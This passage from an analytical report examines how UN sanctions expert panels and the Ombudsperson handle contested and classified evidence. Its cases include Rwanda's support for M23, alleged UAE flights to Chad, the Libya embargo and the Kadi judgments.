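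The most sensitive question was whether the RSF was getting weapons through Am Djarass airport in Chad, and the panel said it could not confirm any transfers to Darfur. Directly below that sentence, it printed a table of RSF supply routes, all of which begin at the airport. A careless reader could easily mistake the table for confirmation of the transfers.

Four of the panel's five experts had to agree on the text of a report, but all five had to agree before the panel recommended sanctions against a person or company. One doubtful expert could therefore block a recommendation, but the report could still name the person or company if the other four agreed.

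The panel named an RSF commander and an allied militia leader as overseeing the looting or trade of gum arabic, an ingredient used in food manufacturing. It based this on interviews with RSF members, former fighters and civilians, and did not recommend sanctions against either man. The passage does not record whether the panel gave the two men a chance to reply. According to the annex, the experts offered one "in most incidents", but they did not list the exceptions. They did print a response from Sudan's government.

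### From an American tip to a finding on Libya

A recent case from Libya shows how a panel can build a finding that does not depend on the secret information that prompted it. Il Foglio's *A UN report exposes the failures of Operation IRINI on arms trafficking* (2026) reports that the cargo ship Aya 1 left Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates for Benghazi on 1 July 2025. American intelligence tipped off Operation IRINI, the EU naval mission that helps enforce the arms embargo on Libya. Greek and Italian frigates stopped the ship, and on 27 July it was taken to the Greek port of Astakos for inspection.

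Greek media reported that the ship had declared a cargo of cosmetics, cigarettes and electronics. It was in fact carrying 240 pickup trucks, 86 of them armoured. IRINI let it continue, and the EU later told Il Foglio that the embargo's exemptions allowed this. In early August the ship unloaded 209 of the trucks in Misurata and took the rest of its cargo to Benghazi.

The Libya panel's report came out on 20 April 2026, almost nine months after the inspection. The panel classified the trucks as military equipment and found that their transfer broke the embargo because nobody had obtained an exemption beforehand. It also said that IRINI had "failed to implement its mandate". Lester (2026) notes in *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* that the panel held three people personally responsible for embargo violations. One was Ahmed Alushibe, whose company owned the ship. He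 had told Il Foglio that the ship carried no weapons, and he has rejected all the accusations.

The American tip served only as a lead. Once inspectors had searched the ship, the panel did not need to know how the United States had learned about the cargo. The EU's claim was also easy to test, because the Libya committee approves exemptions and would know if it had approved this one.

Other parts of the finding are harder for an outsider to check. The panel said 26 of the trucks went to Katiba 55, an armed group it accused of abuses at a migrant detention centre. The inspection in Greece could not have established where the trucks went. Owning a ship also does not prove that the owner knew what was in its containers, so the case against Alushibe personally needed evidence beyond the cargo.

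Il Foglio broke the story in August 2025 and presents the UN report as confirmation of its own work. It also goes beyond the panel findings it describes, reporting on its own account that the trucks' final recipients were the RSF in Sudan and that Greece let the ship go after secret negotiations. Readers should keep those claims separate from what the panel found.

### The team that reports what states believe

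The team monitoring Islamic State and Al-Qaida works quite differently, because the groups it covers are secretive and the best information about them often comes from intelligence services. The team's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) states that it is based on the contributions and assessments of UN member states. Where possible, the report gives either their consensus or the range of their views.

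For example, the *Thirty-fifth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025), issued that February, described the identity of Islamic State's leader as unclear. The group had announced only a pseudonym, Abu Hafs al-Hashimi al-Qurashi. The team reported "growing confidence among some Member States" that he was Abdul Qadir Mumin, the head of the group's Somali branch, but added that other states still had doubts. If he was Mumin, the team wrote, Islamic State might be deliberately moving towards a less centralised structure.

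The team did not say who it thought was right. The *Thirty-sixth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025), issued in July, reported that some states believed Mumin was the leader but that opinion "remained divided". By February 2026, still only "some Member States" believed he was the overall leader. A year of reporting had not settled the question, and readers could not tell how many states "some" meant.

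They also could not tell how independently those governments had reached their conclusions. If one intelligence service tells four allies that Mumin is in charge, five states may report it to the team, and their apparent agreement will rest on one source. The Sudan panel can reduce this problem by asking each witness how they know what they report. The monitoring team could ask governments the same question, but originator control may prevent them from answering.

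The team uses the same method for smaller claims. In February 2025 it mentioned that Al-Qaida's de facto leader was reportedly in Iran, and added in a footnote that another state denied any Al-Qaida personnel were there. A year later it reported that some states had confirmed that a Nigerian militant, Abu Musab al-Barnawi, died in April 2023, while others maintained that he was alive and running media operations.

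Many of the reports' most precise details come from a single government. One state told the team that foreign specialists had delivered 75 drones to a Syrian armed group on 15 October 2024, accompanied by eight engineers and intelligence officers. These figures make the claim sound well established but do not corroborate it. The team rightly attributed the claim to one state, and a newspaper that omits the attribution presents an allegation as a UN finding.

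Disagreement between states can also prevent the sanctions committee from acting. Two states linked the Majeed Brigade, a Baluch separatist force in Pakistan, to groups already under UN sanctions. Others thought there was too little information to show that it met the criteria for listing. The committee decides by consensus, so one member's objection would be enough to keep the brigade off the list.

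The July 2025 report contains a more unusual disagreement, in a footnote to a paragraph on JNIM, an Al-Qaida affiliate in West Africa. There, one of the team's own experts "contextualizes the changes imposed in this paragraph". The footnote does not explain what the changes were or who imposed them. It is useful to know that someone apparently altered the text over an expert's reservations, but readers cannot judge whether the alteration made the paragraph more accurate.

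### People named without a remedy

A person named in a panel's report may be harmed long before any committee acts. Ricart found that people often treated panels' findings as carrying the Security Council's authority, even though the Council did not always adopt their recommendations. After the Angola report, the Council welcomed the panel's work and asked the committee to consider the responses of the states concerned, but did not itself assess the panel's evidence.

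Critics also complained that panels applied a low threshold of evidence and did not attach enough documents to support their conclusions. Some of those accused by the panels threatened to sue. Ricart argued that the panels' work was partly judicial and that they should therefore adopt procedural protections drawn from human rights law and the practice of commissions of inquiry.

A right of reply helps, but less than an appeal would, because the same experts who made the allegation decide whether the answer is convincing, and nobody independent can order a correction. The UN sanctions Ombudsperson cannot help someone a panel has named but the committee has never listed, because that person has no listing to challenge.

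In 2014 Australia, Finland, Germany, Greece and Sweden sponsored a High Level Review of UN sanctions, which produced 150 recommendations. The review's compendium (United Nations, 2015) deals with people named in experts' reports separately from due process for those already under sanctions. The organisers presented the proposals as ideas worth considering, and said that they did not represent a consensus and that the sponsoring governments had not endorsed them.

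Representatives of the expert groups told the review that panels should, in some areas, have clear and public methodologies, including standards of evidence. The United Nations compendium records that they wanted this partly because they thought governments would feel more secure in dealing with such panels and would share more information with them. Some cited the 2006 standards as useful guidance, but experts also pointed out that panels have different mandates and work in very different political and security conditions.

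The Sudan panel's annex states how many sources the panel required, so anyone accused of ordering an air strike in Darfur can argue that the panel had fewer. But the panel keeps much of its source material on file with the UN, and the annex does not provide for anyone independent to hear the complaint.

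## How accused states contest panel findings

A trader or militia leader named in a panel's report can do little more than write to the panel. An accused government can also hire lawyers, lobby members of the Security Council and attack the experts in public. A permanent member of the Council can end the panel's mandate. In 2012, Rwanda used most of these methods to contest one of the best documented findings a UN panel has made.

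### Rwanda and the M23 rebels

In spring 2012 soldiers in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo mutinied and formed a rebel movement called M23. The UN's Group of Experts on the country, coordinated by Steven Hege, told the sanctions committee on 13 June that Rwanda was supporting the rebels. The experts set out their evidence in an addendum to a report they had already delivered. Agenzia Fides' *Controversy for the publication of a UN report* says publication was temporarily blocked because of the addendum's sensitive contents. Suluhu's *Some thoughts on the M23 addendum to the UN Group of Experts* (2012) attributes the addendum's release in late June to the outcome of an argument inside the US State Department.

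The experts accused Rwanda of helping to create M23, recruiting for it, arming it and sending Rwandan troops into Congo to fight alongside it. They relied mainly on interviews with more than 80 former fighters, which they checked against accounts from villagers, politicians, border officials, Rwandan soldiers and serving members of M23. They used photographs and documents as supporting evidence.

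Rwanda published a long rebuttal in July. The experts answered it point by point in October, in an annex to *Final report of the Group of Experts* (Hege, Alusala and colleagues, 2012).

Rwanda's first complaint was that it had no right of reply. The experts replied that they had visited Kigali from 14 to 17 May, but that officials had given them only one half-hour meeting. Congo Research Group's *Rwanda’s rebuttal to the UN Group of Experts* describes that meeting as largely a chance for the government to say it would not discuss specifics. On 25 June Hege briefed Rwanda's foreign minister, Louise Mushikiwabo, in New York. According to the experts, she listened to the findings without commenting, then told a press conference that Rwanda had not had an opportunity to look at the allegations.

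Rwanda was wrong to claim that nobody had consulted it, as Congo Siasa's *Rwanda's rebuttal to the UN Group of Experts* (2012) pointed out. But Hege briefed Rwanda only one day before the addendum went to the committee, and only because committee members had asked for the briefing. That did not give Rwanda time to check a general's leave records or trace old ammunition. The experts returned to Kigali for three days in July to hear a full response, but by then the allegations were public.

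Rwanda also objected to anonymous witnesses. It argued that former fighters in Congolese custody would say whatever their captors wanted, and that the experts could not use their testimony without telling Rwanda who they were and letting it question them. The concern about custody was reasonable. The experts replied that no Congolese officials had attended the interviews, and that until 7 June Congo's government had been trying to settle the matter quietly and had told its officers to hide Rwanda's role from the experts. That makes coaching unlikely for most of the interviews.

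Rwanda had a much weaker case for demanding names, because naming the witnesses could have put them in danger. The experts wrote that Rwandan officials had followed them and questioned their interpreters. In Kigali, officials had also read out the names of people they suspected of talking to the experts, to see how the experts would react.

### The details Rwanda challenged

Some of Rwanda's factual objections exposed weaknesses. The experts had found that an M23 commander, Sultani Makenga, had a private store of more than 500 rounds for a 75 mm cannon, a type that Congo's army did not officially stock. Rwanda said it had destroyed its own stock in 2008. Officers invited the experts to see the remains but showed them only heaps of dismantled rifles, saying the rounds were at the bottom. The experts doubted this because the only safe way to destroy such rounds is to blow them up in open country,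 and the heaps were less than a kilometre from Kigali's airport.

That was a good reason to distrust Rwanda's explanation, but the experts then went too far. They asked a regional arms-control centre in Nairobi for its records of weapons destroyed in Rwanda and received a list covering only small arms. They concluded that Rwanda had destroyed no 75 mm rounds, which a list of small arms cannot show. Rwanda also pointed to earlier UN reports that Congolese rebels had possessed several 75 mm cannons, so the ammunition could have come from somewhere else.

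The experts' replies about individual officers varied in the same way. Rwanda said that General Emmanuel Ruvusha had been on leave when he supposedly helped Makenga. The experts had three witnesses who had seen him at a border base on 5 May, which properly answers the objection. Lieutenant Colonel Jomba Gakumba was teaching at a military academy, where one of the experts had met him in April. The experts replied that he could have done both jobs because the academy was less than three hours' drive from the town where he allegedly helped M23, but this shows only that the allegation was possible.

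None of this weakened the main finding much. The experts had sorted their evidence into seven kinds of violation, partly so that one mistake would not discredit a whole category. They also had evidence that did not depend on former fighters. After bandits attacked the experts' car in M23 territory, they asked a rebel commander for an escort. He radioed for one, and the soldiers who came identified themselves as Rwandan special forces. Those troops were in Congo legally, under an agreement between the two governments, but they were not supposed to respond to requests from the rebels.

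Rwanda's defence minister, General James Kabarebe, argued that his soldiers could not be in Congo because people would recognise them too easily. This accidentally strengthened the evidence of more than ten villagers, who had told the experts that they recognised Rwandan troops by their discipline and bearing.

The experts also claimed support from intelligence agents in southern Africa, Europe, Uganda and Burundi. This deserves less weight, because nobody outside the group could tell whether these services had their own sources, and because in the same report the experts accused senior Ugandan officials of helping M23.

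### The attack on the coordinator

Rwanda's government accused Hege of denying the 1994 genocide and sympathising with the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu rebel group based in Congo. It cited an unpublished discussion paper that listed him as the contact. The experts replied that the paper was about the difficulty of demobilising the FDLR, and that the massacres of Hutu refugees it mentioned were also described in a UN report. They pointed out that they had investigated the FDLR's supporters with help from Rwandan military intelligence.

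In September a former FDLR officer told UN staff in Goma that he had met Hege many times, and that Hege had given the FDLR weapons and told it to blow up bridges in Rwanda. The officer did not recognise Hege, who was interviewing him. After learning who Hege was, he eventually said that people from Rwanda's presidency had spent two months preparing him by telephone to tell the story at a press conference. This is the Group of Experts' account, but other UN officials were in the room.

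An expert's bias can matter when a finding depends on his personal judgment of a witness. Rwanda had some reason to ask about Hege's earlier writing, but six experts signed the report, and different members had interviewed many of the witnesses more than once. To show that bias affected the report, Rwanda needed to identify evidence that Hege had distorted or left out.

### What followed for Rwanda

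The experts made no substantive changes, and their final report placed Kabarebe at the top of M23's chain of command. In early August, before that report came out, The EastAfrican's *Congo crisis* (2012) reported that donors were already suspending aid because of the experts' findings. Germany held back €21 million, Britain later withheld £21 million, and the United States cut a symbolic $200,000 in military aid. In October Rwanda won a seat on the Security Council, so from January 2013 it sat on the committee that received the experts' reports.

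M23 lost its territory in 2013 but returned in force from late 2021, and later groups of experts again found Rwandan troops fighting beside it. In July 2024 the experts estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan troops were in eastern Congo, and a year later they described Rwanda as directing the rebels' operations. In February 2025, after M23 had taken the cities of Goma and Bukavu, the Security Council unanimously called on Rwanda's army to stop supporting the group and leave Congo. Rwanda's government has since spoken mostly of "defensive measures" on its border.

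These later findings came from different experts, and they make it very hard to believe Rwanda's original claim that Congolese intelligence had invented the whole story. They do not prove what Ruvusha did in May 2012.

### The Emirates and the flights to Chad

In January 2024 the UN published a more cautious finding about arms supplies to Sudan's RSF paramilitaries. Since June 2023, flight trackers had seen many cargo planes flying from Abu Dhabi to Am Djarass in eastern Chad. Newspapers reported that the planes carried weapons for the RSF, and a Sudanese general accused the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Chad of running the operation.

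The UN Panel of Experts on the Sudan wrote that these allegations "were credible". Local leaders and members of armed groups in Chad and Darfur had told the panel that workers unloaded weapons at the airport several times a week. They said convoys of one to three trucks then left by the western gate for the border, where the RSF took over the cargo. The panel described this route as fact. It was more careful about the Emirates' role, and did not write that it had verified the contents of any plane.

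The panel sent its findings to the UAE on 14 December 2023. The UAE replied on 21 December, denying any part in arms shipments and saying that the planes carried humanitarian aid, including a field hospital for Sudanese refugees. The panel delivered its report to the committee the next day, so the experts printed the reply but had almost no time to investigate it.

In its reply, the UAE acknowledged 122 flights to Am Djarass, listed the weight of various supplies and invited the experts to visit the hospital, according to Sudan War Monitor's *Full Text*. Specialists in flight tracking doubted that a field hospital needed so many flights. An investigator could compare the planes' capacity with the listed weights. If each plane could carry 40 tonnes, 122 flights could have delivered almost 5,000 tonnes, and the UAE would have to explain why the listed supplies weighed far less, if they did.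 The planes might have flown half-empty for innocent reasons, so a discrepancy would only show investigators where to look next.

Sudan's government accused the UAE again in March 2024. SourceMaterial's *UAE ‘used Russian mercenary group to arm Sudan rebels’* describes a 78-page letter listing 43 flights to Am Djarass since the previous July. The UAE had already admitted to many more flights, but the two governments disagreed about the cargo. The Emirati ambassador, Mohamed Abushahab, called the accusations an attempt to distract attention from the Sudanese army's failings, and in June he told his Sudanese counterpart in the Security Council to stop "grandstanding", according to ABC News' *Sudan accuses UAE of fueling war with weapons to paramilitary rivals*.

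Outside researchers went further than the panel. *International actors*, published by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), cites Conflict Observatory research that concluded with "near certainty" that weapons were still moving from the UAE to the RSF through Am Djarass. The US State Department funded that research, but the researchers reached the same conclusion about Iranian weapons for Sudan's army, so they did not accuse only one side's backers.

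### How the Emirates used the next report

In its next report, published in April 2025, the panel said only that it could not confirm transfers through Am Djarass to Darfur. The New Arab's *UAE accused of fuelling Sudan war* reports that the same experts gave more detail in a leaked paper, where they tracked 24 heavy cargo planes landing at Am Djarass in 2024 and identified three land routes that smugglers probably used to take weapons into Sudan. Some of the flights were linked to companies previously involved in illicit arms transfers. According to the Guardian, which obtained the paper, the experts did not know what the planes had carried, and four of the five thought the evidence fell short of their standard for an arms transfer.

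The experts were right not to call the flight pattern proof, but they could have published it and explained what was missing. Leaving it out made it easier for the UAE to misrepresent the report. Virgin Radio Dubai's *UAE upholds UN report dismissing Sudanese Armed Forces allegations* (2025) quotes Abushahab saying that the report "does not make a single finding against the UAE", which is at least arguable. Gulf Today's *UN report refutes Sudanese army's charges against UAE* (2025) reports that the UAE's mission went further and said that the panel "categorically refutes" the army's allegations. That was false, because the experts had neither confirmed nor disproved the allegations and had not withdrawn their earlier finding.

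The UAE's opponents had exaggerated too. Sudan War Monitor reported the 2024 finding under a heading that stated as fact that the UAE had armed the perpetrators of the Darfur massacres. "Credible" is a poor word for a panel to use without defining it, because some readers will take it to mean "proved" and others "unproven".

The ammunition itself may provide better evidence. Reuters reported in late April 2025 that Bulgaria had told the panel that in 2019 it exported to the UAE mortar rounds with the same serial numbers as those from the November 2024 ambush in North Darfur. Serial numbers can link the rounds to an Emirati purchase without relying on a secret source, though they can't show who passed the rounds on or when.

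### North Korea and the end of a panel

The Security Council created its panel on North Korea in 2009. The panel's eight experts included one from each of the Council's five permanent members. North Korea admits few outsiders, so the panel relied heavily on satellite images and other information from governments, especially the United States and its allies.

By 2018, the Security Council had limited North Korea to 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum a year. That year, the United States told the sanctions committee that tankers had brought illicit cargoes to North Korean ports 89 times between January and May. Russia and China asked for more evidence and blocked a declaration that North Korea had reached the limit.

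Russia and China had a fair point about the size of the breach, because the American estimate depended on how full the tankers were. The tankers would have carried about 1.4 million barrels at 90% of capacity, but only slightly more than the limit at a third of capacity. Both estimates meant a breach, so to refute it Russia and China needed to show that the Americans had miscounted the visits or that many of the ships were nearly empty.

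That September the panel altered a report after Russia objected to passages about violations involving Russians. The American ambassador accused Russia of editing an independent report, and the United States then blocked publication of the altered version. For a time nobody outside the committee could officially read either version. Blocking a report for any reason prevents states from checking its evidence.

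By early 2024 the panel was looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia complained that the experts were repeating biased Western information, and it had wanted the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions. The sanctions and the committee remained in place, but the panel closed at the end of April.

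Shortly before the panel closed, Reuters obtained a report by three of its experts, who had examined missile debris in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv and concluded that the missile was North Korean. They could not independently establish who had fired it, but Ukraine had supplied trajectory data that pointed to a launch from Russia. The report answers part of Russia's complaint, because the experts inspected the debris themselves and said which part of the case relied on Ukraine, which was at war with Russia.

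### The eleven-state replacement

In October 2024 eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team: the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It has no UN mandate, so Russia cannot veto it or delay its reports.

The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. According to the report, North Korea delivered up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, and sent more than 11,000 troops. The second report, in October 2025, covered computer crime. The team estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025, about half of it in a single attack on the exchange Bybit.

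The team drew on information from the eleven governments and on work by outside researchers and security companies. Some of its findings are easy to corroborate. Russia and North Korea had publicly confirmed the troop deployment in April 2025, and anyone can follow stolen cryptocurrency on public ledgers, although linking a thief's account to North Korea requires other evidence. The ammunition total is much harder to check, because it depends on governments' estimates of what ships and trains were carrying.

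North Korea called the team illegitimate and defended its military ties with Russia as a sovereign right. The charge of partiality is stronger against the team than it was against the UN panel, since most of the team's eleven member states were helping Ukraine and none was friendly to North Korea. Chinese and Russian experts on the UN panel could question its draft reports, and governments that distrusted Washington could still cite the final versions. The new team can publish faster and may see better intelligence, but it has to persuade sceptical governments with evidence they can check themselves.

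### Objections a reviewer could settle

Anonymous sourcing was the most serious problem in these disputes, because an accused state cannot question a witness or an intelligence service it cannot identify. Publishing the names would have endangered witnesses in Congo and ended some governments' cooperation. An independent reviewer who could read the files would have resolved much of the objection without exposing the sources. The reviewer could have checked how many of the group's 80 fighters were still in Congolese custody, or whether two governments' reports about a tanker came from the same photograph.

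Confidentiality would still have been hard to maintain. In August 2012 Hege's group sent the committee a confidential letter naming the Rwandan units and commanders involved in recent attacks. Rwanda apparently obtained a copy, since it publicly criticised parts of the letter. It did not dispute the details about the units, although it had earlier insisted that the allegation could only be credible with such details.

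### Congo v. Uganda

Judges tested a UN panel's work when Congo sued Uganda at the International Court of Justice over the military intervention Uganda began in 1998. In 2001 the panel, which was investigating the plunder of Congo's natural resources, had accused senior Ugandan officers of involvement. Uganda responded by appointing a judicial commission led by the British judge David Porter. The commission criticised the panel's evidence, but after taking its own testimony it confirmed that senior officers were involved.

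In its judgment of December 2005, the Court gave special attention to evidence from people who were directly involved and had been questioned by experienced judges. The Porter commission had gathered evidence this way, and both sides accepted its report. The Court was wary of material prepared specially for the case or from a single source. It relied on UN documents when they had probative value and, where necessary, were corroborated by other credible sources.

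On that basis the Court found that Ugandan soldiers, including the most senior officers, had looted gold, diamonds and other resources, and that Uganda was responsible for their conduct. It did not find that looting was government policy. The panel had therefore identified the right people, but the Court could be confident of this largely because Uganda had commissioned an inquiry that tested the same allegations. In 2022 the Court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million in reparations, including $60 million for natural resources.

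Rwanda and the UAE have avoided this kind of test. In 2006 the Court held that it had no jurisdiction over Congo's case against Rwanda. In May 2025 it removed Sudan's case against the UAE from its list, because the UAE had never accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes under the Genocide Convention.

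## Classified information and the UN sanctions Ombudsperson

Congo could sue Uganda at the International Court of Justice because both are states, but a person on a UN sanctions list cannot bring a case there. Until 2007, someone who thought the Security Council had put him on the Al-Qaida list by mistake had to find a government to take up his case. After that he could write to a "focal point" in the UN Secretariat, which forwarded his request to the governments concerned but did not examine the evidence. The Council created the Ombudsperson in December 2009, largely because European judges had begun to strike down the sanctions.

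### The Kadi judgments

A government that proposes a name to the sanctions committee may mark parts of its case confidential, and the other members approve the name by not objecting before a deadline. A member with no intelligence of its own on the person has little basis for objecting, so one government's undisclosed file can be enough for approval. In the weeks after the attacks of September 2001, the committee approved names quickly, and the people concerned generally received no reasons.

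One of them was Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman accused of financing Al-Qaida, which he denied. The committee listed him on 17 October 2001, and the EU, which carries out UN sanctions through its own regulations, froze his assets two days later. He could not sue the UN, so he sued the EU.

On 3 September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Kadi's favour. It said that it could not review the Security Council's resolution but had to review the EU regulation fully against fundamental rights. The EU had told Kadi nothing about the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself and the judges could not check whether the freeze was justified. They annulled the regulation as it applied to him but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi for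 comment and froze his assets again.

European governments now faced a conflict between the UN Charter, which required them to freeze the assets of everyone on the list, and EU law, which might forbid it. The Security Council first responded by creating an Ombudsperson, who could gather information and report to the committee but could not recommend an outcome. Any one committee member could still veto a removal. In September 2010 a lower EU court annulled Kadi's second listing. It held that the Ombudsperson was no substitute for a court, partly because of that veto and partly because the state that proposed a listing still decided what the listed person could learn.

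The Security Council strengthened the Ombudsperson's office in June 2011. The American delegate told the UN Security Council (2011) that the reforms would "enhance the authority" of the Ombudsperson. In October 2012 the committee removed Kadi from the list after the Ombudsperson reviewed his case. The EU institutions and Britain had already appealed the 2010 ruling, so the Court of Justice still had to decide what the EU should have done.

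### What the 2013 judgment required

On 18 July 2013 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals. It held that the EU must give a listed person the reasons it has received, hear the person's response and carefully consider whether the reasons are well founded. If the person goes to court, the EU must show that at least one reason sufficient for the listing has a solid factual basis, and the person does not have to prove that the reasons are unfounded.

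The EU need not produce the whole file, but the judges decide only on what they receive. If the material does not support a reason, they disregard that reason. The Court also explained what should happen when the EU wants to keep evidence from the person for security reasons:

1. The EU cannot use secrecy as a ground for withholding the evidence from the judges themselves.
2. The judges decide whether there are good security reasons for withholding it from the person. If there are not, and the EU still won't disclose it, they ignore it.
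3. If the reasons are good, the judges look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary.
4. They then decide how far the person's inability to answer the evidence reduces its weight.

The Court accepted none of the allegations against Kadi. One was that meetings to plan an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia may have been held at a Sarajevo bank in which he owned shares. The Court thought this was specific enough for him to answer, but he had denied it in detail and the EU had produced nothing to support it.

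The Commission could hardly have done so, because it had only the committee's summary. A weakness of the judgment is that EU judges can demand everything the EU has but cannot obtain files held in Washington or Riyadh. However, when a state refuses to share its evidence, the court counts the gap against the sanctions rather than the person, which is the judgment's strength. A person who wins in Luxembourg still stays on the UN list until the committee or the Security Council removes him, and until then countries outside the EU must keep his assets frozen.

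### How a petition proceeds

The committee removed Yassine Chekkouri from the sanctions list in 2024. The UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (September 2024) gives the dates in his case, which show how long a successful petition can take.

The Ombudsperson sent Chekkouri's petition to the committee on 23 June 2023 and began gathering information. In this stage, the Ombudsperson asks the state that proposed the listing, the person's own state, committee members and any other relevant government for facts and supporting documents. The stage normally lasts four months and can last six. In Chekkouri's case, it ended on 23 December.

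The dialogue with the petitioner came next, which normally lasts two months and can be extended by two more. The Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner, usually in an interview in the country where he lives, and may go back to governments with his answers. On 23 April 2024 the Ombudsperson gave the committee a comprehensive report. Such a report sets out the information and recommends either removing the person from the list or keeping him on it. The committee heard the Ombudsperson present the report on 21 June, removed Chekkouri from the list on 23 August and sent him a redacted copy of the report two weeks later.

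The two months between the presentation and the removal come from a rule the Council adopted in 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. If they do not all agree, any member can have the question sent to the full Council, which has another 60 days to decide, and the sanctions continue in the meantime. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the person on the list, he stays there unless the committee agrees to remove him. In three recent refusals, the committee decided on the same day as the presentation.

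Before 2011 a government could keep someone on the list just by objecting to their removal. Now it has to persuade fourteen others or defend the listing in the Council. A permanent member could probably still veto the removal there, which is an important limit on the office's power, but it would have to do so openly and against an independent report.

### What the test asks

Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, chose to test whether there was a reasonable and credible basis for each listing. The quantity, quality and substance of the information all matter under this test, so material that no criminal court would admit can still count.

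The test applies to the present, so a petitioner can succeed by showing either that he never had any link to Al-Qaida or Islamic State, or that he had one and has since cut it. According to the September 2024 report, the Ombudsperson makes no assumptions about what the committee knew when it listed someone, and does not review that decision. A successful petitioner may therefore never learn officially whether the original listing was a mistake.

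The Ombudsperson also does not have to accept a national court's conclusions. If a listing rests on a conviction, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson compares the evidence behind the conviction with the petitioner's explanation and anything else it has gathered. The Office has pointed out that this comparison can undermine a listing from the start, since the committee had not heard from the petitioner when it listed him.

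### Which governments share classified information

Because the Ombudsperson cannot compel disclosure, the office negotiates standing terms with individual states for access to classified material. A list kept by the United Nations names two states with formal agreements, Austria and Romania, and 19 with less formal arrangements:

| Region | States |
|---|---|
| Europe | Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Switzerland |
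| Elsewhere | Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Iraq, New Zealand, the United States |

Syria also agreed in January 2016 to share information case by case. The office's reports give a total of 22 agreements or arrangements, one more than the list shows.

Russia and China are not on the list, and neither are Saudi Arabia, Pakistan or Egypt, whose intelligence services probably know a great deal about Al-Qaida. Iraq is the only state in Asia or Africa with a standing arrangement. The United States did not sign until November 2015, more than five years after the first Ombudsperson started work. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2017) counted 19 agreements and arrangements, and the total rose by only three in the almost eight years after that. By March 2025 the office had sent a model text to several more governments, including three in Southeast Asia.

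A state can share a classified file with the Ombudsperson without signing an arrangement, and signing one does not oblige it to share. Signing before a case starts lets both sides agree on what the Ombudsperson may see and how the comprehensive report may refer to it. Once the case is under way, the deadlines leave little time for negotiation.

That last point matters because the report goes to all fifteen committee members and, since June 2024, also to the proposing state, the petitioner's own state and any other government that supplied substantial information. A government might trust the Ombudsperson with an intercepted call but not want Russia, China or the petitioner's government to read about it. The Council has confirmed that originator control applies. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025), the resolution now in force requires the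 Ombudsperson to respect any confidentiality restrictions set by the state that supplied the information.

### When the petitioner cannot answer

Since 2021 petitioners have received a redacted version of the comprehensive report, and in June 2024 the Council wrote this practice into its resolution. The office describes the copy as nearly complete, with cuts only for security reasons. It is an improvement on the summary that petitioners used to get, but they receive it only after the committee has decided. During the dialogue, when their answers could still affect the decision, petitioners know only what the Ombudsperson is free to tell them.

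Suppose a government lets the Ombudsperson read the transcript of a recording in which the petitioner seems to promise money to an Al-Qaida cell in Yemen in 2012, but only if the Ombudsperson tells nobody else about the recording. The Ombudsperson can still ask the petitioner whether he sent money to Yemen that year, and he may produce receipts for a cousin's hospital bills. But he cannot point out that the voice on the recording is his brother's, because he does not know about it.

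The office's recent reports set out a principle but give no formula for how much to discount such evidence. In the March 2024 *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson*, the UN Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, wrote that a petitioner should know the core of the information behind the listing and be able to respond to it. In the Yemen example, the core is the claim that the petitioner financed a particular cell, which the Ombudsperson may be able to put to him without mentioning the recording. If the government forbids even that, relying on the transcript would be hard to reconcile with the principle, although Malanjum did not say that the Ombudsperson must ignore the transcript.

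The Ombudsperson can partly make up for the petitioner's absence by asking what he would have asked, such as how the government identified the speaker, whether anyone traced a payment, and whether a second source confirms the allegation or an ally simply passed on the same transcript. If the government will not answer, the Ombudsperson could sensibly follow the 2013 Kadi judgment and give the evidence less weight because the petitioner could not respond to it. But the test is so undemanding that even heavily discounted evidence might be enough to keep him on the list, especially alongside an old conviction. The petitioner also has no equivalent of the special counsel at the Lebanon tribunal, who could read the secret material and then argue for an accused, so the Ombudsperson has to both think of the objections and judge them.

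### When governments stay silent

The Ombudsperson often has too little secret information. Between September 2023 and March 2024, the office sent 37 requests to governments in six cases. It received 21 responses containing information, while eight states replied that they had none and 18 had yet to answer in the cases still open. Some governments gave only their opinion on whether the person should stay on the list. Malanjum complained that proposing states sometimes took a "hands-off" approach to defending their own listings. He also found that information from the UN's own monitoring team was "not extensive" in the four cases open in September 2024.

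Malanjum said that a state's silence should not by default count against the petitioner, and that it can even mean that no information exists to justify the listing. That inference is doubtful, because a government may have a convincing file that it refuses to share, or may be slow to reply. The argument for making the state bear the risk of its silence is much stronger, because the petitioner has no control over the file and the proposing state can avoid losing the case by sharing enough to support the listing.

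Under this rule, a dangerous person could be removed from the sanctions list because no government would disclose the file. A committee member that has the file can still ask the Council to decide, and a government outside the committee can ask a member to make that request. Since 2011, a government that chooses to keep its information secret has therefore had to accept some risk of losing the listing. Those who had given the ICC prosecutor confidential information in the Lubanga case faced a similar choice after the judges stayed the trial.

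### Results up to 2025

By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions. Of these, 105 had completed the full process, and the committee had granted 72 and refused 33. As a result of the successful petitions, the committee removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list. It had also removed four people before the Ombudsperson finished reviewing their cases, and one petitioner had withdrawn.

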